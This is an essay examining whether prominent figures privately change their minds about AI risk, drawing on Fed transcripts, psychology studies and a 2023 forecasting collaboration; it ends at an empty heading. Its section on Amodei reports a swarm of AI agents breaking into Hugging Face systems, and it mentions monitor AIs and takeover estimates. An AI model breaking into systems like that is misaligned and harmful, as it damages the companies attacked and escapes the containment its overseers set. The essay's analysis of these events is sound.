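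Over the same years he grew closer to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. He had once found its members' reasoning thin and their plans unrealistic. By 2016 he called the movement the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group", and one of his housemates had worked at Bostrom's institute. He expected readers to wonder whether his friends had changed his mind, and said his social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one".

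This is hard for anyone to judge by introspection. Karnofsky also describes a loop in which taking AI risk seriously raised his opinion of the community, which in turn made its arguments more credible to him. Both changes could have been reasonable, but he was moving towards people whose respect he increasingly valued. Returning to his earlier view would now be much harder, because he works at the AI company Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

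### Becoming less worried

Bengio has also moved in the other direction. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". In January 2026 he told Fortune that he was much more optimistic than he had been three years earlier. He credited research at LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded in 2025. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he had proposed building "Scientist AIs", which try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it and could also monitor riskier systems.

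As with his first change, he spent months or years thinking and doing research, then announced the result in an interview rather than conceding to an opponent. But the incentives were different. Becoming worried in 2023 was painful because it cast doubt on his life's work, while becoming hopeful in 2026 reflects well on his current work and could help a nonprofit that needs donors. These incentives are a good reason to seek outside opinions of the method, but they don't show that he is wrong. Someone who has spent years on a possible solution may also be well placed to see that it is promising.

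He became more optimistic because of a possible remedy, so he didn't have to accept LeCun's view that the danger was exaggerated. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a more awkward change when he publicly rejected arguments for AI risk that he had once helped to develop.

### Yann LeCun before and after Meta

LeCun's views help test the idea that employers shape what researchers say. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and was its chief AI scientist during most of the recent debate. In June 2023 he called the idea of AI posing a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor reports that he accepted machines would eventually outsmart people but thought it would take many years. He compared worrying about their safety now to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. When he later dismissed the threat as "complete B.S.", PC Gamer ran a headline calling this the attitude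 to expect from a company "with so much skin in the AI game".

LeCun told colleagues on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He then criticised Meta freely. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he admitted the company had published misleading test results for its Llama 4 model. If he had been hiding doubts about AI safety for Meta's sake, this would have been a good time to reveal them.

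Yann LeCun's position stayed the same, or perhaps hardened. He said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). At a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed slowing development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He was still using the comparison with jets.

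This is fairly good evidence against the simplest employer explanation, that LeCun said what Meta wanted to hear. It doesn't rule out other interests. His new company, AMI Labs, also develops AI and could lose from strict rules, and he had a decade of public statements to defend. But conviction explains the record at least as well. LeCun has long argued that language models don't understand the physical world well enough to lead to human-level AI, and in January 2026 he warned that the industry was heading towards a "dead end". Someone who believes this will see each impressive new language model as weak evidence about superhuman AI. In Seoul he said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software.

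### Dario Amodei on slowing down

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has announced what sounds like a large change of mind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". If companies in democratic countries slowed down, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought democracies could manage at most "a slight moderation", if they denied their rivals advanced chips.

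Eight months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that over the previous few months he had "become convinced" that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could cause catastrophic damage.

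In the follow-up on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that the company's theory of change "remains the same", and that stopping or pausing AI development was still "both infeasible and undesirable".

The November post is therefore mainly a change of policy, putting into practice the change of view he had announced in September about how much slowing down is necessary and possible. The change is real but smaller than the titles suggest, since he had already allowed for some moderation in January and has never endorsed a halt. Neither post gives a new probability of catastrophe. His main position, that the risks are serious but that careful developers can make them very small, seems largely unchanged.

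He also presents the change as a response to events. In September he wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. That may well be true, and it also allows him to recommend slowing down now without conceding that the people who signed the pause letter in 2023 were right.

Delaying a model costs money, so it is better evidence of belief than an essay. But Anthropic may also gain from a delay, since Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Amodei's post a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That would probably require international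 coordination, because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China.

### Identity-protective cognition

Amodei saw the Hugging Face incident as a warning about misaligned swarms of agents, but LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed containment. He also said that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", and singled out effective altruism, which he called "super toxic".

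Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, attributes groups' different readings of the same evidence to what he calls identity-protective cognition. In his theory, people tend to accept or dismiss evidence in whatever way protects their standing in groups that matter to them. This can serve their interests, because one voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but could lose that voter friends who disagree.

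In the best-known test, published in 2017, Kahan and three colleagues asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table. Some people saw results for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, although the figure of 223 makes the cream look effective. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice the lower rate, whatever their politics. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as changes in crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column labels for half of the participants, so the right answer favoured gun control in only one version. Liberals and conservatives both did better when the right answer suited their side, and the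 gap was largest among those who were best with numbers.

Critics doubt that this shows people protecting their identities. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand point out that liberals and conservatives also start with different beliefs about gun control. Someone with good reason to think that bans reduce crime may sensibly check a table more carefully if it suggests otherwise, which would produce the same pattern even if identity played no part. The finding about numerical skill is also in doubt, because in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans.

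The theory describes the incentives on both sides of the AI debate quite well. Many people who worry about AI risk share employers, funders, friends and sometimes houses, so anyone among them who concluded that the risk was negligible could lose a lot. Karnofsky found that some AI researchers who were not worried about the risk feared that even discussing it would make them look unserious.

Kahan's theory fits the individual cases less well. Bengio and Hinton moved away from what most of their profession then believed, although as Turing Award winners they risked less by doing so. Bengio describes discomfort about whether he could think well of himself, which is closer to cognitive dissonance than to Kahan's theory. LeCun's reading of the Hugging Face incident follows from his long-held opinion of language models, as the critics' version predicts. Unlike Kahan's voter, prominent figures hold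 opinions that can affect laws and research budgets, so being wrong may have serious consequences. This gives them more reason to be accurate, though it may also make an error more painful to admit.

Kahan's design would be easy to adapt. Researchers from both camps could interpret the same table of safety-test results, with the labels swapped for half of them. Half would see a model behaving better after training, and the other half would see it behaving worse. To meet the critics' objection, the experimenters would also have to measure what each person believed beforehand.

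### When the changes happened

The people who changed their minds had usually known the relevant argument for years, but they announced the change fairly soon after making it:

| Person | Knew the argument by | Changed their mind | First said so in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2007 | 2013 to early 2015 | June 2014 |
| Bengio | About 2019 | Winter and spring of 2022–23 | March 2023 |
| Hinton | 2015 | Early 2023 | May 2023 |
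| Amodei, on slowing down | 2023 | Mid-2026 | September 2026 |

None of them is known to have changed their mind during a debate. Bengio took part in the Munk debate three months after he signed the pause letter. Karnofsky had discussed his tool argument with MIRI's supporters before publishing his critique, and their weak answers made him more confident in it. These people eventually changed their minds because of something they hadn't expected, such as a new AI system, a security incident or the reception of a book. This fits the arithmetic of updating, in which a familiar argument should have little effect the second time. A debate transcript would therefore not have shown the change even if nobody had been worried about losing face.

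These cases are a poor guide to how often prominent people change their minds, because the table can include only those who announced it. The short delays are especially misleading, because someone who changed their mind in 2016 and has kept quiet since would have the longest delay but would be missing from the table. All four people were also unusually secure when they spoke, as a tenured professor, a scientist about to retire, or the head of an organisation. A junior researcher whose job depended on one camp might have waited longer.

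The selection could also distort the direction of change. Suppose ten well-known people became more worried and ten became less worried, but eight of the first group announced it and only two of the second did. The public record would show four people becoming more worried for every one becoming less worried, although the true numbers were equal. Such a gap is plausible because a famous scientist who comes to fear his own invention is news around the world, while someone who stops worrying about AI may just start working on something else.

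## Do people change their minds in private and keep it off the record?

To count the people who changed their minds about AI risk and kept quiet, a researcher would need both their public statements and a record they didn't expect outsiders to read. Such a record exists for one group of experts.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates for the United States. Its members are the seven Federal Reserve governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional banks. All of them join the discussion, though only twelve vote at any one meeting. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. They then erased the tapes, as members believed, but first they typed up nearly everything on them and kept a copy. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more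 open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay.

The transcripts from before November 1993 therefore show what members said when they thought no outsider would read it. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had told Congress that in closed meetings the "prevailing views of many participants change as evidence and insights emerge" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*). He warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Greenspan was defending his own committee's privacy, but his prediction was specific enough to test.

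Meade and Stasavage (2008) were the first to do so, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. They used a dataset that Meade had built by reading the transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 and noting whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. They found that members voiced less disagreement with him once they knew the public would eventually read their words.

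Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, broke down the same data by type of member. They compared 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 meetings after it, counting only members who had a vote:

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Governors who spoke against the proposal | 17 | 5 |
| Bank presidents who spoke against it | 31 | 22 |
| Governors who voted against it | 16 | 2 |
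| Bank presidents who voted against it | 19 | 11 |
| Members who spoke against it but voted for it | 27 | 16 |

The last row gives the clearest evidence here that people kept opinions from the public. Between 1989 and 1992, members spoke against the proposal 48 times in what they took to be a private meeting, but in 27 of those cases they then voted for it. The votes were public, and anyone who saw only those would have counted these members as supporters. Some may have changed their minds during the discussion, but the committee also had a strong custom of showing unity. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that once the majority view was apparent, members were expected to "rally around it". He never voted against a proposal. Many of the 27 votes were probably concessions by people who still disagreed, unlike debaters who have been persuaded but won't admit it.

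Governors became much quieter after 1993 than the bank presidents did. Swank and colleagues think the governors moved some of their disagreements out of the official meeting. In their model, the public can't tell whether an interest rate was right, even afterwards, so it judges the committee by whether its members agree. Skilled people looking at the same economy should usually reach the same answer, so open disagreement suggests that some members aren't skilled. Members who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to settle their differences before the official meeting.

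Meyer's memoir supports this. He described a meeting of the governors, without the bank presidents, on the day before the full committee met. The discussion there was "a much truer give-and-take" than the prepared speeches that followed. But Meyer joined the Fed in 1996, so he could not say from experience whether the governors had talked less before committee meetings when they thought nobody was keeping transcripts.

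### More conformity and more preparation

Hansen, McMahon and Prat analyzed the wording of statements with an algorithm that sorts words into topics by how they occur together, then estimates how much of each statement belongs to each topic. Their main comparison covers the 19 members serving when the news broke, over the four years before and the four years after.

In the part of the meeting where members debated interest rates, the average member used 30% more words after the change but spoke 16% less often. Members also asked 29% fewer questions and cited 45% more numbers. Prepared speeches seem to have replaced some of the conversation, much as Greenspan had predicted. But the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, and the economy was changing at the same time.

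To get around these problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans in the same meetings. Newer members still have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. In the interest rate debate, they cut back on questions more than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. The difference was about half the number of questions an average member had asked before 1993. Relative to the veterans, they also kept to fewer topics and were about 3.5% more likely to go along with Greenspan, as measured by the algorithm.

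Publicity seems to have done some good in the earlier part of the meeting, a discussion of the economy that members prepare for over weeks. After 1993, newer members brought more data to this discussion than veterans did and raised a wider range of topics. Their colleagues, especially Greenspan, took up those topics more often. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity made newer members more conformist but also better prepared, and that the second effect was at least as strong.

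The evidence for conformity is the weaker of the two. The algorithm's estimate of how likely members were to go along with Greenspan hardly changed when averaged over all 19 of them. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison of newer members and veterans using Meade's hand-coded record of disagreement, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. *The effect of “sunshine” on policy deliberation*, another study of the transcripts, found that publication had no independent effect on how often members gave reasons for their views.

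A much longer series of meetings supports the finding that disagreement fell. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision 22% of the time, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. After 1993, disagreement with the chairman fell by about ten percentage points among governors and four among bank presidents.

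Iaryczower and colleagues do not think this made policy worse. Governors tended to favour lower interest rates than the bank presidents did, and the two groups moved closer together once they knew outsiders would read the transcripts. According to the researchers' statistical model, members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their habitual leanings, and so made the right recommendation more often. That conclusion depends on what the model counts as the right recommendation. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* reports a laboratory experiment with a more mixed result. Publicity strongly affected how often committees made mistakes. The theory behind the experiment predicts that public committees pool their information badly but make fewer mistakes when the best choice is to leave things as they are.

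None of this research tracked a member's opinion from the start of a meeting to the end, so it doesn't show how often members changed their minds in private. It does show that experts have expressed one view in a closed meeting and voted for another in public, and that they talk differently when they expect outsiders to read their words, even if that won't happen for five years.

Publicity pushed people at the Fed towards agreement, but according to the reputational explanation of AI debates, it keeps people from agreeing. Both can be true if people try to agree with whoever their reputation depends on. At the Fed, that was the chairman and the majority. In a debate about AI risk, it is more likely to be the debater's own side than their opponent. If so, publicity should also discourage debaters from criticising their allies, though a transcript of a debate between opponents would be unlikely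 to show this.

### Madison on the Constitutional Convention

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met behind closed doors. James Madison, one of the most influential delegates, later gave a reason very close to Greenspan's, which the historian Jared Sparks recorded decades after the convention in *Jared Sparks Journal*. Madison said the delegates' opinions were at first so varied and crude that they needed long debate, during which they changed their minds. If they had committed themselves in public at the start, they would have thought consistency required them to hold their ground. In secret, "no man felt himself obliged to retain his opinions any longer" than he believed them. Madison thought a public convention would never have produced a constitution.

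This is a more direct description of hidden changes of mind than anything in the research on the Fed. Madison was saying that publicity would have left delegates defending opinions they no longer held. But this is Sparks's account of what Madison recalled in old age about an arrangement that had produced his greatest success, and we can't test how the delegates would have behaved in public. Secrecy also made bargaining easier, and Sparks has Madison praising the delegates' "yielding and accommodating spirit". A delegate could give way on one clause to win another without changing his mind about either.

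### Scientists and their own findings

Julia Rohrer and colleagues (2021) looked for private changes of mind more directly in the Loss-of-Confidence Project. They collected statements in which psychologists described a published result of their own that they no longer trusted and explained what had gone wrong. They also surveyed scientists in a range of fields. Many had lost confidence in one of their own findings, but few of those who had lost confidence had said so publicly.

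This is the best evidence that experts often change their minds about their own published claims without telling their readers, but it doesn't show that they keep quiet to protect their reputations. Someone who stops believing a paper that hardly anyone cites may see no point in announcing it, and journals offer no obvious place to do so. Scientists who had changed their minds in this way may also have been more willing to answer the survey. Giving up one result is also a much smaller step than giving up the view a career is built on. A psychologist can give up one experimental result and keep the theory it was meant to support, just as Hanson could grant a point about Cyc and keep his case against a sudden takeoff.

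Adversarial collaborations come closer to a debate, because each side has a theory to defend and an opponent who is watching. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 people who had taken part in 18 of these projects, mostly in psychology and economics and none of them known to concern AI risk. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied, on the promise that their answers would stay confidential. One of the questions was whether either side had changed its beliefs by the end:

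| Answer | Share | People, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs changed | About 34% | 10 |
| Beliefs did not change | 24% | 7 |
| It was complicated | About 41% | 12 |

The 34% is the share of scholars who reported a change when asked about both sides, not the share who changed their own minds. Those who reported a change said either that the two sides had moved by similar amounts or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five people complained that their opponent had not moved far enough, and nobody said that the results favoured the opponent.

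Among the scholars who gave complicated answers, some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, and one objected that scientists' beliefs are irrelevant to science. One participant doubted that people change their minds much in these projects, but thought they did open them "a little wider".

A confidential survey was a fairly safe place for these scholars to say they had privately concluded that their opponents were right. None did, which is some evidence against large hidden changes of mind among people whose work involves arguing. But only people who had finished or nearly finished a project replied, and those whose theories did well may have been more willing to talk about it. They also had to recall their earlier views, sometimes many years later. Isch and colleagues suggest surveying people before and after a project instead.

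Isch and colleagues raise the possibility that pride also affected what the scholars believed, so that they had no change of mind to hide. A neutral arbiter who had overseen several projects had a simpler explanation. This arbiter had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, and thought the results had not given anyone a good enough reason to, since they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

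### Alex Turner's two weeks

Turner, the alignment researcher who publicly rejected arguments he had helped to develop, has said that he gave up his whole view of AI alignment over about two weeks in early 2022, after four years of building it. Another researcher, Quintin Pope, persuaded him, mostly in comments on shared documents.

A second change of mind took about ten minutes. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which means giving a system's behaviour a score, called reward, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Turner had spent thousands of hours on the theory of systems that maximise reward. In mid-2022 he read another paper describing agents as trained to maximise reward, asked himself what evidence there was that trained systems pursue it, and could think of almost none.

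Turner was replying to someone in a forum discussion who had argued with another researcher in comment threads, where neither had persuaded the other much. This person thought that was reasonable on both sides, because each had spent years working through the subject in detail and a few short comments were unlikely to change either one's view. Turner replied that this explanation makes people feel good but isn't true. He thinks people in comment threads put a lot of effort into not looking wrong and forget that they are supposed to be finding out what is true. He added that he sometimes feels the same way.

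Both of them could be right about different arguments. Years of thought are a good reason to be unmoved by an objection one has already considered, but not by a new one. Turner's two examples seem to involve new objections, since Pope's arguments were new to him and he had never asked the question about reward. So it matters how often a comment thread contains something new to the people in it. Turner's examples can't show this, because he picked them for being fast and doesn't say how many shared documents left him unmoved.

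A third example shows why some resistance is useful. In early 2023 an experiment seemed to contradict a theory Turner favoured about how training shapes what a system values. He went for a walk and seriously considered that the whole theory might be wrong. When he got back, he found that he had plotted the data incorrectly and that the results matched the theory's prediction. He tells this as a story about being willing to doubt, and it is one, but if he had announced his doubts before checking the plot, he would have had to retract them the same day.

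Turner's account is a good first-hand report that a large change of mind can happen in private and in writing. He went on to publish his new views, so he did not keep the change hidden. He thinks people in comment threads are mainly too busy defending themselves to change their minds, rather than hiding it when they do. Bengio similarly attributes his own slowness to change his mind to looking away from the problem.

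### Hidden opinions and hidden updates

People often keep an opinion private without having changed it. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2022. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that MacAskill's first book, *Doing Good Better*, had played down longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. Wiblin had the impression that MacAskill took quite a long time to be fully convinced. MacAskill replied that the book would have been broader if it had fully represented what he and his colleagues thought at the time. His publishers, for example, opposed including more about animals because they didn't want the book to seem too weird.

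Wiblin inferred a change of mind by comparing an old public statement with a new one, but at least part of the difference came from what the old statement had left out. The same mistake is possible with AI risk. A researcher who never mentioned extinction in 2018 and talks about it constantly now may have become more worried, or only more willing to say so as the subject became respectable.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, told the same podcast that he had held back his main reason for supporting open-source AI, meaning systems that anyone can download and modify. He entered the field to defend it because he feared that a few companies would otherwise become too powerful. In public he wrote more about innovation and the spread of the technology, because he believed those arguments too and they made more sense to people at the time.

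Refuting the argument about innovation would therefore have given Ball little reason to change his position, since it rested mostly on something else. The audience might have thought he was refusing to admit defeat. A debater who loses an argument on stage but keeps the same position may be stubborn, or may hold it for reasons that never came up.

Ball also said that he would bet in financial markets on expectations about AI that he would not use to recommend policy, because a policy that affects many people requires more confidence. This reason for holding back has little to do with reputation, and a cautious scientist might share it.

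Campaigners met a similar mix of motives when they circulated a one-sentence statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They aimed it at people who had worked on AI safety research, mostly outside the leading companies. According to the campaigners, some agreed with the statement's central point but wouldn't sign. Some didn't want to put themselves forward in public, and some worried about using up the safety community's limited political influence. But others disliked an ambiguous word, didn't consider themselves experts, wanted the statement to mention their own concern, or objected that it didn't say how a ban would end.

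The campaigners wanted signatures and may have overestimated how much the others agreed with them. They gave no numbers, so nobody can tell how many people were protecting their reputations and how many just disliked the wording. One forum commenter blamed the method, arguing that the organisers should have asked researchers what they would be willing to sign before drafting a sentence. A missing signature is poor evidence that someone disagrees, and none of the reasons the campaigners listed involved a change of mind.

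### Staff at AI companies

Employees of AI companies have stronger reasons than most people to keep their opinions to themselves. Their employers can fire them, and a worried remark to a journalist could damage a product their colleagues are about to release. Even Hinton waited until he was leaving Google to speak freely about the risks.

Anonymous reports from inside a company would be hard to interpret as evidence of hidden changes of mind, even if many employees told a journalist they no longer believed their company's strongest models could be released safely.

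These people might be judging new models on new test results, even though the words "no longer" would suggest that they had changed their minds, mostly out of public view. An engineer who considered the last model safe and considers this one dangerous may have held the same view of AI risk throughout. A report about "many employees" also couldn't be compared with any one employee's earlier statements, so it couldn't show whether anyone had publicly defended a view they had given up. It would reveal even less about the people who debate AI risk on stage, many of whom work elsewhere.

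### Particular debaters

None of this evidence can show whether a given debater has privately changed sides. Researchers could compare Fed members' private and public opinions only because somebody had kept transcripts that the members didn't know about. Nobody appears to have published anything comparable for Yudkowsky, Hanson, LeCun or the other participants in the recorded exchanges. LeCun's views have stayed steady since he left Meta, which is some evidence that he wasn't hiding doubts for his employer's sake, but he could still be hiding them for his own.

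Suppose that 20 out of 100 prominent debaters have substantially changed their minds, but only 5 of them have said so publicly. Of the 95 who have announced no change, 15, or about 16%, have changed their minds privately. An observer who knew these figures would initially put the chance that a particular debater had changed their mind at 20%. Years of public consistency from that debater should lower the estimate only to about 16%.

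If only five of the 20 kept quiet, the figure would be 6%. If all 20 did, it would stay at 20%, and a debater's consistency would be no evidence of whether they had changed their mind. No survey has measured how many AI debaters have changed their minds or how many of those have kept quiet, and the figures for psychologists or central bankers may not apply to them. Accusing a particular debater of secretly knowing better is therefore a guess, and so is taking that debater's consistency as proof of sincerity.

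## Do people move more on AI risk when their reputations are shielded?

If an audience keeps debaters from changing position, they should move more without one. Nobody appears to have tested this with the best-known debaters. The closest substitute is the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which 22 people who disagreed argued for eight weeks and were not named in the published results.

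### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023. It followed the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and skilled forecasters had disagreed about AI and hardly persuaded each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Two were experts in a relevant field, and nine were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on questions mostly about geopolitics. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. The organisers expected this group to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some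 of its members.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a shared online platform and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned outside experts in three one-hour sessions.

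| Group | Median before | Median after | Odds before | Odds after | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 832 | Up by a factor of 1.2 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | Down by a factor of 1.3 |

The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start of the project and 208 times at the end. If each further project narrowed the gap by the same factor, closing it would take about eleven more projects.

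The arguments probably had less effect than these figures suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI just after GPT-4's release. Another had reconsidered how often the arrival of *Homo sapiens* had led to the extinction of other human species, and one gave no reason. The sixth, who went from 65% to 55%, credited the project's discussions. This person now put about 10% on AI taking over without causing extinction, so their estimate of the chance of a takeover may not have fallen.

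Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Their median rose but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether they moved towards the other group depends on the average used.

Some individuals moved much more than the medians did. One sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a period in which AI systems would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior. Another started at 3%, raised their estimate after a discussion of why AI systems might seek power, then lowered it because they expected regulation to hold back open-source AI, and finished at 2%. Comparing only the first and last figures would miss the effect of the concerned group's arguments on this person.

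A third sceptic estimated a chance of about 50% that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They realised this meant the forecast was already too low, and raised it tenfold. They later raised it again, in an update that began "Sheepishly updating again", and ended at one in a million. Apart from that hint of embarrassment, participants seem to have revised their numbers quite freely, sometimes in both directions.

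### Who could see the forecasts

The published results refer to participants only by alias, and the data files in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository also use aliases. Rosenberg and colleagues changed quotations to American spelling so that British spelling would not identify anyone. Participants could still identify themselves, and two did so in the comments on a forum post about the results.

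The participants had much less protection from one another. They met on video calls, which the organisers recorded and mostly moderated, and posted their reasoning on a platform where the others could read it. The organisers had to remove names from some of the written comments before publishing them, so at least some participants probably knew whom they were talking to. One member of the concerned group declined to go into technical detail "in a relatively public setting like this".

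The project therefore shielded participants from the general public but not from their colleagues and opponents. For someone who works on AI safety, the opinion of colleagues and funders may matter more than the public's. A concerned participant who lowered their estimate from 25% to 1% would have done so in front of others from the same field, and a funder of that field was paying for the project.

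The sceptics are a better test in this respect because most were general forecasters with no career in AI and probably no public position on it to defend. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post argued that sceptics had little to lose by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2 or 3%, whereas safety researchers have a reason to believe they are right, since that would make them among the most important people in history. Yet the median sceptic moved no further, measured in odds, than the median concerned participant.

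One participant replied that the organisers had picked these superforecasters for their scepticism, so their failure to move was weaker evidence about the arguments than it would have been from a random group. Another participant, one of the two experts among the sceptics, thought it was still some evidence, because the superforecasters could have raised their estimates by a few points if the discussion had exposed flaws in their early thinking. The selection matters a great deal for judging whether the arguments are good, but less for judging the reputational explanation, which has trouble explaining why people with little reputation at stake did not change their views.

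The project had no comparison group of similar people arguing publicly under their own names. Such a group might have moved even less, but with eleven people on each side, a modest effect of anonymity would have been hard to detect. The results do make it unlikely that many of these 22 people had privately changed their minds a lot and were only waiting for a safe place to say so. They are not direct evidence about Yudkowsky or LeCun, who have far more to lose.

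### Commitment without an audience

Anonymity allows people to state an update they have already made, but it does much less to weaken the commitments they have made to themselves. Each participant wrote down an estimate at the start and then gave reasons for it, and the sceptics had already done this once in the tournament. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students held to an answer more firmly after writing it down, even with no audience. Spending eighty hours writing about their own forecasts also gave participants plenty of time to bolster them.

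The format may also have strengthened group loyalty. The organisers sorted people into two camps by opinion, and some participants came to write about the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team". One sceptic objected to the label because they considered themselves concerned about the risk, even though they gave it a much lower probability. Anyone who changed sides would have been leaving a team they had worked with for weeks, even if no outsider ever found out.

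Anonymous forecasts can't reveal the effect of either kind of commitment if it has already shaped what people believe. The small changes in this project are therefore better evidence against the idea that people hide changes of mind than against the idea that commitment makes beliefs harder to change.

### Waiting for one's peers

For both the concerned group and the sceptics, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Ngo, Shah, Soares and Neel Nanda) would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. All but Nanda took part in the 2021 MIRI conversations. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

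| Event by 2030 | Who is forecasting | Chance it happens | Their risk estimate if it does | Their risk estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the five researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |

These figures are medians, mostly from people who spent ten minutes or less on each question. The median sceptic would not change their own estimate if the alignment researchers changed their minds, but would multiply it by ten if the superforecasters became worried.

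This could be group loyalty, which Deutsch and Gerard called normative influence, where people go along with others to be accepted by them. It could also be what they called informational influence, where people treat others' opinions as evidence. A sceptic who trusts superforecasters' judgment can reasonably think that if they all became worried by 2030, something alarming must have happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think informational influence is the more likely explanation, but they leave separating the two to future work.

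Both explanations predict that people will follow their own side more than the other. Loyalty has more trouble explaining why the concerned group would also take notice of the superforecasters, though less than of the alignment researchers. During the project, one sceptic openly deferred to the other participants, doubling their forecast because most of the others were higher and citing the wisdom of crowds. A study could separate the explanations by showing participants the evidence that had changed their peers' minds, letting them judge it, and only then telling them what their peers had concluded. If participants found the evidence weak but still changed their forecasts a lot, loyalty would become the more likely explanation.

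Even when people defer to experts reasonably, the experts' worries about their own reputations can mislead them. The concerned group's question was about what the five researchers would *say*. Suppose three of the researchers privately halve their estimates but keep quiet for fear of upsetting colleagues. Seeing no announcement, the median concerned participant would settle on about 32%, but would have dropped to 6% if they had known. They would be badly wrong about what the experts think, even with no reputation of their own to protect.

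### Conceding to a machine

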